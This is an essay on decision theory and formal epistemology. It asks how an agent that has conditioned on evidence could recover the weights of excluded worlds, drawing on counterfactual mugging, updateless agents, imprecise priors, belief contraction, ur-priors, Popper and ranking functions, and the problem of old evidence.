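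An updateless agent can't use a meeting with Omega to lower No-mega's weight, because No-mega rewards the policy that the agent had before it met anyone. This answers a reader in the original discussion who dismissed No-mega because an agent who has met Omega can be nearly certain that Omega exists, while No-mega remains as unlikely as ever. A defender of the thought experiment argued that its description fixes the environment, including the absence of any relevant No-mega. That stipulates that b is zero, which works for the textbook case, but an agent that met Omega in real life would have no guarantee that b is zero.

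The worry grows with the number of possibilities in the prior. *In Defense of Open Minded UDT*, a later post, imagines worlds run by lizards that reward agents for updating normally. These worlds might affect the behaviour of an updateless agent with a broad prior long after it had learned that it did not live in one. A commenter objected that ordinary Bayesian agents have a similar problem, since one might give a high prior to a God who rewards people after death for never eating apples. The post's author agreed but thought that updateless agents have it worse. Another commenter replied that the lizards would bias a choice only if they outweighed beings with the opposite tastes. The author conceded having overstated the case but doubted that everything would cancel.

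### Choosing without a single prior

An agent that remembers nothing about the coin could use every compatible prior instead of picking one. In the standard mugging, these priors give heads every weight from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Under the most cautious rule, the agent prefers a policy only if it is better under every prior in the set. This rule doesn't settle whether to pay, because paying is better than refusing when the prior weight on heads is above 1/101 and worse when it is below.

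Two other rules do give an answer. *Maximin* picks the policy whose lowest expected value across the priors is highest. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, call the equivalent rule for losses perhaps the best-studied and most commonly used in the literature. *Minimax regret* measures how far a policy's expected value falls short of the best policy's under each prior, and picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

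| Policy | Lowest expected value | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$100 | $100 |
| Refuse | $0 | Just under $10,000 |

Under maximin, the agent refuses, because paying loses $100 if tails was certain all along. Under minimax regret, it pays, because refusing gives up almost $10,000 if heads was nearly certain. The agent has avoided choosing a prior, but it now has to choose a rule, which determines whether it pays just as completely as a prior would. Maximin leads to the same decision as any prior that gives heads a probability below 1/101.

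Remembering a little about the prior can remove this disagreement. If the agent knows that it gave heads a probability of at least 0.1, paying has an expected value of at least $910, and the agent should pay under both minimax regret and maximin. Adding a second predictor can reverse the choice under minimax regret. Suppose the agent remembers that the coin was fair but not how it divided the probability of heads between Omega and No-mega. The greatest regret from paying is then $5,050, if No-mega had all of that probability, and the greatest regret from refusing is $4,950, if Omega had all of it. The agent should therefore refuse under minimax regret, and it should also refuse under maximin.

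Regret also depends on the menu of options. In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015), Halpern and Leung ask whether the menu should include opportunities that the agent has already passed up, and show that the answer can greatly affect behaviour. In the mugging, suppose the agent once turned down a bet that would have won $20,000 on tails and lost $15,000 on heads. If the menu includes the bet, the greatest regret is $20,100 for paying, $20,000 for refusing and $25,000 for the bet, so the agent should refuse. If the menu excludes it, the agent should pay. To apply the rule, an agent without its prior would therefore have to decide which past opportunities to include, and remember them.

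An agent using maximin pays in some versions of the mugging. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Vanessa Kosoy claimed that infra-Bayesianism, a theory that applies maximin to sets of hypotheses, solves counterfactual mugging, Newcomb's problem and others like them. This is compatible with the table above because the result depends on what the set contains. If every prior in it gives heads a probability of 0.5 and they differ only about other matters, paying has a worst-case expected value of $4,950. The theory's update rule also keeps a term for the expected utility on the branches that the evidence excludes, which the agent needs to compare paying with refusing.

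An agent that uses a set of priors can also plan one choice and later make another even when there is no predictor. Grünwald and Halpern cite an example from Peter Walley in which someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Suppose the agent can bet on the second toss, winning $2 on heads and losing $1 on tails. Before the first toss, a plan to take the bet whatever happens has an expected value of 50 cents under every prior in the set, because each toss on its own is fair. Once the agent sees the first toss, at least one prior in the set makes tails certain on the second. The worst case is then a loss of $1, so an agent that follows maximin turns down the bet it planned to take.

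Grünwald and Halpern explain the reversal as a change of game. Under maximin, the agent chooses as if it were playing against a bookie who picks the least favourable prior. The plan is best if the bookie must pick before the first toss, and declining is best if the bookie picks after seeing it. With a single prior the bookie has nothing to choose, and the reversal can't occur in problems like this one. It also can't occur if every piece of news is possible and the set of priors is *rectangular*, which roughly means that it contains every combination of one prior's weights for the news with the posteriors of others. So an agent that replaces its lost prior with a set may face a reversal that couldn't have occurred with the original prior.

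### Ceasing to care about the excluded worlds

An agent that refuses Omega needs none of these rules, because its posterior is enough for it to decide to keep the $100. If an updated agent doesn't value what happens on heads, it loses nothing it wants when it loses the weight of heads. A participant in a later discussion of the problem asked why such values should not be acceptable, since an agent that doesn't care about its counterfactual selves seems perfectly consistent.

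Such an agent can be described either as having changed its beliefs, setting the probability of heads to zero, or as having kept its prior and stopped caring about heads. Under the second description, differences between policies in the heads case no longer count, so the sum that decides between two policies is λ × D(Q). This has the same sign as D(Q) because λ is positive, so the agent makes exactly the choices it would have made by conditioning.

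The second description allows for degrees. Suppose the coin is fair and the agent still cares about the heads world, but only k times as much as about the actual one. With Nesov's stakes, it should pay if k is above 0.01, so slight concern is enough. With a prize of $101, it should pay only if k is above about 0.99. To choose like its earlier self, an agent therefore has to know both how likely it once thought the excluded worlds were and how much it still cares about them.

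Wei Dai goes further in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* and suggests that the prior itself may be a measure of concern. He lists four things that the weights on possible worlds could mean:

- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
- All worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in.
- Worlds are real to different degrees, and the weights are those degrees.
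- All worlds are real, and the weights are how much the agent cares about each.

All four readings trouble him because the weights seem arbitrary. A prior held before any observation should reflect total ignorance, yet it has to give some worlds more weight than others. He leans toward the last reading because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. The mathematics permits this reading because expected utility multiplies each world's weight by its utility, so doubling a world's weight has the same effect on choice as doubling everything at stake there.

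If Dai is right, an agent that looks for its lost prior is trying to find out what it used to care about. There is still a fact about what that was, so recovery can succeed or fail. But an agent that adopts different weights has changed its values without making a mistake about the world, and it needs some further reason to go back to the old ones.

Respondents to the post worried that this made belief too easy. One asked why people shouldn't adopt a prior on which everything turns out as they would like. Dai answered that people can't simply choose such a prior, for the same reason that they don't change their utility function to give everything infinite utility. He then asked whether the respondent, if given a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real, would put all his money into lottery tickets or go on much as before. If he would go on as before, Dai suggested, he already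 cares more about some worlds than others. The respondent called this a good point, but added that when he tried wishful thinking in his youth, he experienced failure. That looks like evidence about which world he is in, and it is hard to restate as a fact about what he cares about.

A commenter on *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* raised a similar point, asking whether caring only about universes in which God exists amounts to giving God a probability of 1, and what happens if the person's own universe has no God. In that case, someone certain that God exists would be mistaken, but someone who only cares about universes with God would not be, even though both might make the same choices. Similarly, if Omega had lied about the coin in the mugging, an agent certain of tails would be wrong, while one that merely doesn't care about heads would not be, though it might have lost money.

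An agent can also do worse by continuing to care about excluded worlds. The discussion of *In Defense of Open Minded UDT* includes an example in which an agent is unsure whether it values puppies or rainbows, with even odds, and will find out before it acts. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if it values rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if it values puppies. Suppose first that each value counts only in the world where the agent holds it. Making whichever it turns out to value is then worth 95 on average, while making rainbows regardless is worth 50, so the agent acts on what it learns.

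Now suppose that, under each value, what the agent would make in the other world matters as much as what it makes in this one. The responsive policy is still worth 95. Always making rainbows is worth 100, because there is an even chance that the agent values rainbows, and if it does, the rainbows in both worlds count. So an updateless agent makes rainbows even after learning that it values puppies. Someone who thinks this evidence should change what the agent does has a reason to want concern for excluded worlds to fade.

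### The reply from earlier commitment

Defenders of paying often answer that the agent would have committed to paying if it had thought about the game beforehand, and that it should now act as if it had made that commitment. This assumes that an agent can be bound by a commitment it never made, and that its earlier preferences should override its present ones. An agent that has stopped caring about heads will deny the second assumption.

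*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* describes an agent that makes commitments retroactively, dating them from when it came into existence or from shortly afterwards, when it knew the basic facts about its universe. According to the post, the agent didn't make them then because no agent has the computing power to think through every possible commitment at birth, so it fills in the valuable ones later. On this view, the agent that pays is finishing a calculation it had no time for earlier.

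Whether a person should pay can depend on how far back the commitment is dated. Suppose the toss took place in the remote past, and on heads Omega would have made the sky green. Anyone who has seen the blue sky has had enough evidence to conclude that the coin landed tails, and would not have gained by committing to pay at any time after that. Only a commitment based on weights from before they first saw the sky would favour paying, and they may never have held such weights in a form that memory could store.

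The reply has a more basic limitation for an agent that has lost its prior, because what the agent would have committed to depends on the weights it had then. With one predictor and a fair-looking coin, the agent can infer from a rough bound that it would have committed to paying, but with two predictors it would have to know a and b to work out which commitment to honour.

### The reply from dynamic consistency

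A related reply appeals to *dynamic consistency*. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) defines this as the requirement that a plan the agent considers best beforehand still seem best to it at any later time. An agent that would refuse Omega violates this requirement because, before the toss, it would prefer a policy of paying. If it knew about the game then, it would pay up to $4,950 to commit itself to that policy.

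An agent that refuses to pay can appeal to a rival of dynamic consistency that economists call *consequentialism*. Under this principle, an agent that has learned E disregards what its options would have brought about in the worlds outside E. Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, states that preferences sensitive to ambiguity, such as those of an agent with a set of priors, must violate one principle or the other, while expected utility with Bayesian updating can satisfy both. But the two are compatible only if what an agent receives in each world depends on what it does in that world. Omega's prediction breaks this condition, so even an agent with one exact prior must either pay and give up consequentialism or refuse and give up dynamic consistency.

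One common argument for conditioning supports paying in the mugging. It shows that, of all the ways to revise beliefs, conditioning leads to the acts with the highest expected utility under the prior, as long as each world's payoff depends only on the act in that world. Anyone who conditions for this reason already evaluates policies by their expected utility under the prior, and paying is the better policy by that standard. Someone who refuses to pay needs a different defence of conditioning, for example that beliefs should fit the evidence whether or not this raises expected utility.

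Side bets show the cost of refusing in dollars. Suppose two agents can each bet on Omega's coin at even odds before the toss. The agent that will refuse stakes X dollars on heads, so it ends with X if the coin lands heads and −X if it lands tails. The agent that will pay can stake X − 5,050 on heads instead, where a negative stake means betting on tails. After Omega's game it has X + 4,950 if the coin lands heads and −X + 4,950 if it lands tails, which is $4,950 more either way. The comparison uses the betting odds in place of the agents' own prior weights. It works only if both agents hear of the game in time to bet, which Nesov rules out.

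Another variation removes the need for a bet. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that pays on both sides gets $9,900 for certain, and one that refuses on both gets nothing, so paying on both is better than refusing on both under every compatible prior. An agent could also plan to pay on only one side, but paying on both is the best of the four policies if each side had a prior weight above 1/101.

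This variation counts against the principle that an agent should never consider what it would have done in an excluded world. A critic in the original discussion replied that the variation gives no reason to pay in the standard mugging. In the symmetric game, the agent may expect its two decisions to match, so paying is a way to get $10,000 in the actual world, whereas paying in the standard game brings no benefit there. One can therefore accept the argument for paying in the symmetric game without accepting that losses on tails are worth bearing for gains on heads.

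An agent can also accept dynamic inconsistency. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* describes "sophisticated" agents, which foresee which plans they would abandon and choose only among the rest. Such an agent would expect itself to refuse Omega, and would buy a binding contract in advance if one were available. Nesov's set-up leaves no time to make a contract, so foresight does not help the agent.

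Economists have also looked for ways to keep dynamic consistency without a single prior. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) derives a dynamically consistent form of minimax regret. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff obtain dynamic consistency for maximin by applying Bayes's rule to only some of the priors in the set. Which priors these are depends on the agent's preferences, the evidence, the available acts and the act the agent had chosen beforehand, so an agent that updates this way has to remember the act it planned. It can then follow that plan without looking up any prior weights, but in the counterfactual mugging the agent never made a plan.

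## Rules for giving up a certainty

An agent may also need its lost weights because the proposition E it conditioned on turns out to be false. Rescorla points out in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization* that this can happen wherever people use Bayesian methods. A scientist updates on an instrument reading, a statistician on a carbon date, and a player on an opponent's move, and any of them may have the fact wrong. Ordinary conditioning can't correct the error, because once E has probability 1, every later update leaves it at 1.

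Formal epistemologists have proposed several rules for such cases. Some deal with *revision*, in which the agent goes from being certain of E to being certain that E is false, as when a patient rereads a letter and finds that her test was negative after all. Others deal with *contraction*, in which the agent merely stops being certain of E. To revise, an agent needs R, the distribution over the excluded worlds, since those are now the only worlds left. To contract, it also needs λ, the weight of E as a whole. The agent in the counterfactual mugging doesn't doubt that the coin landed tails, but to compare policies it needs the weights a contraction would give it, which don't take the report of tails into account.

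### Contraction as a mixture

Peter Gärdenfors set out a probabilistic theory of contraction in his book *Knowledge in Flux* (1988). His rule needs the agent's current function Q, a revised function Q* for the case where E is false, and a number a between 0 and 1. The contracted function is

Q⁻ = aQ + (1 − a)Q*.

Q* gives E probability zero, so all its weight lies on the excluded worlds. The rule therefore has the same form as the formula for compatible priors, λQ + (1 − λ)R, with a in place of λ and Q* in place of R.

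The agent can't get Q* by conditioning Q on the falsity of E, because Q gives that a probability of zero. Gärdenfors lays down postulates that any revision must satisfy, and some of them tie the revisions for different propositions together, but many functions meet them all. The postulates don't fix a either. An agent with the posterior (1/3, 2/3, 0, 0) over four worlds could contract in any of these ways:

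| a | Q* | Contracted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (0, 0, 3/7, 4/7) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) |
| 0.9 | (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2) | (0.3, 0.6, 0.05, 0.05) |
| 0.5 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 0) |

The top two results are the priors of the two agents who disagreed about all four worlds before learning E and agreed afterwards. An agent that already has the right a and Q* can use the rule to recover either prior.

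Gärdenfors also requires that conditioning the contracted function on E lead back to Q. Theorists of all-or-nothing belief call the corresponding requirement "recovery", which is confusing here because the agent recovers its present certainty, not its old prior. All three rows of the table satisfy this requirement.

### Levi's confirmational commitments

In *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980), Isaac Levi has the agent settle these numbers in advance. An agent's *full beliefs* are the propositions it takes for granted. Its *confirmational commitment* is a rule that specifies which probabilities to use with each body of full beliefs it might come to hold. Levi allows the rule to assign a set of probability functions to each body, but a single function is enough to illustrate the idea.

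| Full beliefs | Weights |
|---|---|
| One of the four worlds is actual | (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) |
| E is true | (1/3, 2/3, 0, 0) |
| E is false | (0, 0, 3/7, 4/7) |

An agent that learns E moves from the top row to the middle one. If it later gives E up, it moves back to the top, and if it decides that E is false, it moves to the bottom. Levi requires the rows to fit together by conditioning, so the top row determines the other two. Here the commitment supplies λ and R, and the agent has to hold it throughout.

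Levi thinks an agent that fully believes E sees no serious possibility that E is false, but may still have good reason to give up that belief. A new observation may contradict E, or the agent may want to give a rival theory a fair hearing. The agent can also change its commitment. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, credits Levi with a version of the complaint that conditioning forbids reasonable changes of this kind. Suppose two theories fit the evidence equally well, but one is simpler and the other unifies more phenomena. A scientist who comes to care more about unification may reasonably move toward the second theory without any new evidence, but conditioning doesn't allow this.

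This freedom matters to an agent that wants its old prior back. If the agent has changed its commitment since it learned E, giving up E takes it to a top row it never occupied. It has then replaced its prior rather than recovered it, even though it followed Levi's rule correctly.

### Conditioning an ur-prior on present evidence

Meacham lists Levi's book among the early sources of a wider family of rules, which he calls *ur-prior conditionalization*. An ur-prior is a standing function that specifies what to believe on any body of evidence. At each moment, the agent should set its credences by conditioning this function, rather than the credences it had yesterday, on its current evidence.

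One advantage of conditioning an ur-prior on total evidence is that the agent doesn't carry its old mistakes forward. Suppose an agent's ur-prior over four worlds is (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) and it learns that w₄ is not actual. It should adopt (1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 0), but it mistakenly gives the three remaining worlds a third each. Then it learns that w₃ is not actual either. If it conditions its faulty credences, it gets (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0). If it instead conditions its ur-prior on everything it has learned, it gets (1/3, 2/3, 0, 0), as it would have without the mistake. Meacham notes that one way of stating ordinary conditioning gives such an agent contradictory instructions, since its new credences have to follow both from its faulty credences and from the ones it held before them.

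The ur-prior rule also deals with forgetting. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads, learns that it landed heads, and then completely forgets the result. Conditioning requires her to remain certain of heads. Under the ur-prior rule, her credence returns to 0.5 because her evidence no longer includes the result. Defenders of conditioning answer that it describes ideal agents, who never forget or make mistakes. Meacham accepts that such a description is worth having, but thinks there is also reason to want a rule for non-ideal agents like us.

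The agent in the mugging hasn't made a mistake or forgotten its evidence that the coin landed tails, so ur-prior conditionalization gives tails a probability of 1, just as ordinary conditioning does. But the agent also keeps an ur-prior that still assigns a weight to heads. An updateless agent could use that weight to compare policies, but ur-prior conditionalization is a rule for belief and doesn't require this comparison.

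### What an ur-prior is

Whether an ur-prior can supply the missing weights depends on what kind of thing it is. Meacham compares three readings.

| Reading | What the ur-prior is | What could fix λ |
|---|---|---|
| Initial credences | The credences the agent began with | The agent's history |
| Functional | Any function that gives the agent's credences at every time when conditioned on its evidence at that time | Times at which the agent lacked E |
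| Evidential standards | Part of the agent's present state of mind, such as what it finds plausible apart from any evidence | The agent's present state of mind |

Other writers define the ur-prior as the credences an agent should have with no evidence. Meacham doesn't count this as a separate reading, because under every version of the rule, an agent without evidence should have credences equal to its ur-prior.

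The initial-credence reading fails for an agent that had E from the start. Meacham imagines a robot built with E already in its memory. Its initial credences give E a probability of 1, so if someone later erases E from its memory, the rule requires the robot to remain certain of E. The reading also fails for an agent that has existed forever, because such an agent has no initial credences.

On the functional reading, an agent has an ur-prior as long as some function fits all its credences over time. Suppose the agent has been certain of E throughout its existence. Meacham observes that if any function fits, infinitely many do, and that between them they give E every probability above 0 and up to 1. λ is the ur-prior probability of E, so there is no fact about the agent's λ. If the same agent one day loses all its evidence and adopts a credence of 0.5 in E, every ur-prior that fits must also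 give E 0.5. But then the credence after the loss determines the ur-prior's value for E, so the ur-prior could not have determined which credence the agent should adopt.

Evidential standards avoid this problem because the agent has them now. They might be its dispositions to form beliefs, its views about what it ought to believe given various evidence, or its intentions. An agent that has always been certain of E can still have standards that leave E uncertain when its evidence is set aside. Meacham considers this the most promising reading, provided that the rule replaces irrational standards with the closest rational ones. He admits that nobody has yet said how to measure closeness, and that several rational standards may be equally close.

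But an agent's standards can change, and Meacham leaves open whether any norms govern how they should change. An agent that consults its standards today may get different weights from the ones it had before it learned E, so it can reliably recover its earlier prior from the ur-prior only if something has kept the ur-prior stable.

### Whether credences should follow present evidence

Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues against the rule that present evidence alone should determine belief. In his main example, a person starts building a duplicate of her own brain in a vat on Monday and switches it on that Friday. On Monday she is confident that she is not a brain in a vat. On Friday, the duplicate has the same experiences and apparent memories as she does. If her evidence consists only of these, and supports being the original and being the duplicate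 equally, the rule lowers her confidence to about one half, even though she has learned nothing she didn't expect.

Schwarz thinks she should stay confident, since people should not revise a belief because of news they had considered irrelevant to it. He supports this with a bet, in a version of the case where she duplicates her whole body and its surroundings. On Monday she pays 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if she once went to school. By Saturday she is unsure whether she is the new duplicate, who never went to school, so she sells the ticket back for 60 cents. She is certain to lose 30 cents, and she could have predicted the loss.

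If Schwarz is right, an agent can't get its old weights back by losing its evidence, because it should often keep the belief after the evidence is gone. His principle is less of an obstacle to an agent that has found a mistake, since discovering that E was a misreading is relevant to E.

Another doubt is whether the rule can be defended on the grounds that following it makes an agent's credences more accurate. Das (2018), in *Accuracy and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, argues that any such defense must assume that an agent can rationally be certain, before it has any evidence, that its evidence will always be true and that it will always know what its evidence is. If false propositions can count as evidence, an agent that needs to retract E is a counterexample to the first assumption.

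### Primitive conditional probabilities

The ratio that usually defines the probability of A given B has no value if B has probability zero. *Popper functions*, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, take conditional probability as basic, so that it can have a value even then. For every B that the function treats as a possible supposition, the probabilities given B must obey the ordinary rules. The probabilities for different suppositions must also fit together:

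P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C).

With finitely many worlds, one can think of a Popper function as a list of ordinary distributions in order of priority. To find a probability given B, the agent takes the first distribution that gives B any weight and conditions it on B. After learning E, an agent with the prior (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) might keep this list:

1. (1/3, 2/3, 0, 0)
2. (0, 0, 3/7, 4/7)

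If the agent supposes that E is false, it uses the second distribution and gives w₄ a probability of 4/7. The list therefore preserves R exactly, but it doesn't contain λ. An agent with the same R that had given E a prior weight of 0.9 would have the same list. If the agent supposes that w₁ or w₃ is actual, it uses the first distribution and becomes certain of w₁, although its prior odds were 3 to 1 in favour of w₃.

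In *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, Rescorla (2024) develops a related approach based on Andrei Kolmogorov's theory of conditional probability. In one of his examples, John is waiting for the result of a test for a rare disease. He gives himself a 2.5 percent chance of having it, and the test is right 95 percent of the time whether or not a person is ill. The chance of illness is 19/58 (about a third) given a positive result and 1/742 given a negative one. John reads the report as positive and raises his credence to 19/58. Then he reads it again and sees that it was negative.

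John can't use the ratio formula, because he now gives a negative result a probability of zero. Rescorla shows that John's unconditional credences don't determine his credence given a negative result, which could be 1/742, 0.5, 0.9999 or 1. A norm that Rescorla calls *Rigidity* picks out 1/742. If an experience affects an agent's credences only by making the agent certain of one test result or the other, the agent's credences conditional on each result should stay the same. John's credence given a negative result was 1/742 before he opened the report, so it should still be 1/742.

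Now suppose that John finds he was reading someone else's report, and wants to be unsure of his result again. The figures 19/58 and 1/742 are not enough for this. He also needs the probability he once gave to a positive result, which was 0.0725:

0.0725 × 19/58 + 0.9275 × 1/742 = 0.025.

If he gave the two results even chances instead, he would put his risk of disease at about 16 percent. Rescorla considers a similar case, in which a scientist decides that she should not have trusted a measurement. He supplies λ by stipulating that she returns to her old credences about the measured quantity, and Rigidity then restores her other credences.

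Brian Skyrms suggested in 1983 that agents should keep a record of their earlier unconditional probabilities. Rescorla objects that this stores more than an agent needs to condition on something that contradicts E. He is right about revision, but he would let the agent drop λ, which is the only number that matters in the counterfactual mugging. A Popper function would be more useful in the version with two predictors, because it would preserve how the heads side is divided between Omega and No-mega. An agent that also remembered that the coin was fair would then have everything it needed.

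Conditional credences can also cover cases to which the old unconditional credences gave zero weight. Rescorla's Pierre lives in nineteenth-century Paris and gives zero probability to there being a rabies vaccine. When a rabid dog bites him on his 35th birthday, he becomes certain that he will die before his 37th. A week later he receives Louis Pasteur's new vaccine, and his credence that he will die by then falls to one half. He could not have found that number among his old unconditional credences, since he had always given the vaccine a weight of zero, so he needed a conditional credence for a case he had ruled out.

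The approach doesn't cover every retreat from certainty. Rescorla's own example is a scientist who becomes certain of a correct measurement and then learns that the assistant who reported it is a pathological liar. She should become less sure, but Rigidity doesn't determine how much. Philosophers also disagree about when to retreat. Timothy Williamson describes someone who puts a red ball and a black ball into a bag and then draws a red ball 10,000 times in a row, replacing it each time. Williamson thinks the person should stop being certain that he put a black ball in. Rescorla thinks the person should remain certain of that and start to doubt that the ball is still there, since it may have fallen through a hole.

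### Ranking functions

Wolfgang Spohn's theory of *ranking functions*, introduced in the 1980s, replaces probabilities with whole-number degrees of disbelief, called ranks. The agent doesn't disbelieve a world with rank 0 at all, and higher ranks mean firmer disbelief. At least one world must have rank 0. The rank of a proposition is the lowest rank of any world in which it is true, and the agent believes a proposition if its negation has a rank above 0.

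When the agent learns E, it also has to settle how firmly to believe it. It shifts the E worlds together until the lowest has rank 0, and shifts the others together until the lowest has a rank equal to the chosen firmness. Here the agent has no opinion about E and then comes to believe it with firmness 5:

| World | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | 1 |
| w₂ | 0 | 0 |
| w₃ | 0 | 5 |
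| w₄ | 2 | 7 |

The agent now believes that one of the first two worlds is actual, but w₄ is still two ranks less plausible than w₃. If the agent gives up E and returns to having no opinion about it, it lowers the ranks of both excluded worlds by 5, which restores the original ranks.

To recover its old ranks, the agent has to know that 5 is the right amount. If w₃ and w₄ had started with ranks of 3 and 5, the agent would already have believed E, and the change would have produced the same ranks as in the table. The new ranks preserve the differences within each group of worlds but lose the old difference between the groups. A Jeffrey shift similarly loses the old balance between the cells. An agent can avoid the loss by remembering how far the evidence moved the excluded worlds. If the agent gives those worlds an infinite rank, which Spohn's theory allows, the differences between them are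 lost as well.

Even a full set of old ranks wouldn't let the agent calculate expected values. Ranks behave like orders of magnitude: a world of rank r has a probability of very roughly εʳ, where ε is some small number that the ranks don't determine. Suppose that before the toss in the mugging, tails had rank 0 and heads had rank 1. If ε is 0.1, heads had a probability of about 0.09, and a policy of paying was better. If ε is 0.001, heads had a probability of about 0.001, which is below the threshold of 1/101, and refusing was better.

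### Old evidence

Philosophers of science have the same difficulty when they ask what a known fact supports. On the usual Bayesian account, E is evidence for a hypothesis H if H is more probable given E than it is otherwise. In 1980 Clark Glymour pointed out that a fact already known with certainty then can't be evidence for anything, because conditioning on it changes no probabilities. For example, astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit did not match Newtonian predictions, and Einstein's general theory of relativity explained why. *Fragmentation and Old Evidence* (Fleisher 2021) cites historical surveys suggesting that scientists considered this the most important confirmation of the theory. But Einstein already gave the facts about the orbit a probability of 1, so by this definition they were not evidence for his theory.

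To measure the support that E gives to H, one needs a function in which E is not yet certain, and a contraction provides one. Let q be the present probability of H, and r the probability that R gives to H. The contracted probability of H is λq + (1 − λ)r, and learning E raised it to q, so the increase is

q − [λq + (1 − λ)r] = (1 − λ)(q − r).

For the commuter whose bus was late, the probability of snow is now 0.6, and among the worlds with a punctual bus it was 0.2. With λ at 0.5, the late bus raised the probability of snow by 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.2, from 0.4 to 0.6. As long as λ is below 1, whether E supports H depends only on R, and λ affects only how strongly. The commuter could therefore learn from a Popper function that the late bus was evidence of snow, but not how strong the evidence was.

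Colin Howson proposed that the missing function is counterfactual: it gives the credences a person would have if she did not know E. Meacham objects that there are several ways to evaluate this counterfactual. One reason is that removing E from a body of knowledge has no unique result. Suppose the commuter knows that the bus is late and that her neighbour is at the stop. Her knowledge can be listed as those two facts or, equivalently, as "the bus is late" and "if the bus is late, the neighbour is at the stop". Deleting "the bus is late" from the first list leaves her knowing that the neighbour is there. Deleting it from the second leaves only the conditional, so she can no longer rule out that the bus is on time and the neighbour is absent. The two deletions readmit different sets of excluded worlds, and so allow different choices of R.

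A defender of Howson could say that the first list is the right one, because the commuter learned about the neighbour separately, by seeing him. That seems correct, but it depends on how she acquired her knowledge, which her present credences don't record. Howson's test has a further problem even where the counterfactual has a clear answer. Meacham borrows a case from Patrick Maher about an author who knows that her work is popular and takes this as a sign that it is important. If she did not know that it was popular, she would not think that popularity was a sign of importance. Howson's test then implies that popularity is no evidence of importance for her, although she does in fact take it as evidence.

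Some philosophers use the credences the person actually had before learning E. Whether E supports a hypothesis then depends on the order in which she learned things. Suppose H is the hypothesis that either E or F is true. Whichever she learns first supports H by making it certain, so the other can no longer support it. Ellery Eells and Branden Fitelson avoid this by starting with her credences from before she had any evidence relevant to H. They add whatever background the question takes for granted, then ask whether E would raise the probability of H. Meacham thinks this works in almost every case, but not for someone who had relevant evidence from the beginning. He suggests replacing her early credences with an ur-prior, and prefers evidential standards for this because they don't depend on her having once lacked the evidence.

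Fleisher's solution is to stop treating a person as having a single set of credences. People can often access information for one task but not for another. Someone may fail to think of a country with three u's in its name, yet immediately agree that Uruguay is one. Fleisher proposes that a scientist can likewise assess a theory with a *fragment* of her mind in which the old evidence is not already certain, while the rest of her mind still relies on it. He argues that rival solutions, including Howson's, already rely on something similar. Such a fragment would still have weights for the worlds that E excludes, so the scientist would never have discarded them.

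However they are improved, these rules will need information beyond the posterior and E, because those two don't determine the prior. Gärdenfors and Howson bring in the missing weights from outside, through a mixture or a counterfactual. Approaches based on commitments, stable ur-priors, conditional credences or ranks keep some or all of the lost information from the start.

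## Stored records, known chances and repeated computation

The simplest way for an agent to keep the weights of excluded worlds is to write them down before it conditions. Only records are meant to recover the prior, because a rule based on simplicity or symmetry gives the same weights whatever the agent used to believe. How much of the prior the agent can restore depends on what it wrote down. Suppose an agent started with the prior (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), learned E and now has the posterior (1/3, 2/3, 0, 0).

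| What the agent kept | Example | What it restores |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the prior | (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) | Every weight |
| A summary | "E had weight 0.3" | λ, but not R |
| A log of evidence | "Learned E on Tuesday" | Nothing, without a prior or an ur-prior |
| A known chance | "A lottery with a 30 percent chance of making E true" | λ, if the prior matched the chance |

### Copies, summaries and logs

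An accurate full copy restores everything. But conditioning the copy on E won't expose an error in the weights of the excluded worlds, so the agent may have to judge how far to trust it. Suppose the agent in the counterfactual mugging finds a notebook with the entry "heads: 0.5" but thinks there is a 20 percent chance that someone altered it from 0.005. The probability-weighted average of the two figures is 0.401, which makes paying worth about $3,950. That average may be a sensible basis for choice, but it isn't the agent's original weight, which was either 0.5 or 0.005.

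A summary takes less room. If the agent recorded that E had weight 0.3, it can work out that the surviving worlds had weights 0.1 and 0.2 and that the excluded worlds had a total of 0.7. It can't divide the 0.7 among them, which matters in the mugging with two predictors, Omega and No-mega. A different summary would have been enough there. An agent that knew the coin was fair could tell that paying was better even if it had recorded only that Omega's weight was 0.1 larger than No-mega's. But it would have had to foresee the problem to save the right summary, and Nesov's agent hears of the game only after the toss.

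A log of evidence is not enough to recover a prior, because two agents with quite different priors can learn the same things on the same days and keep identical logs. But an agent that also has a prior or an ur-prior can work out what it should have believed on any date by conditioning on the entries up to then. The two together are therefore more useful than a copy of the agent's credences at any one stage.

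The agent then has to decide which date's probability to use. An early response to Nesov's problem replaced the coin with a marble in an urn. If the marble is red, Omega may give the agent 1,000 units of utility, and if it is blue, Omega asks for 1,000. Suppose that over years of investigating the colour, the agent gave red a probability of 0.5 at the start, 0.7 later and 0.4 most recently, and Omega now shows it a blue marble. Because the stakes are equal, the agent should pay if the probability it uses for red is above 0.5. It should therefore pay if it uses 0.7 and refuse if it uses 0.4, while at 0.5 the two policies tie.

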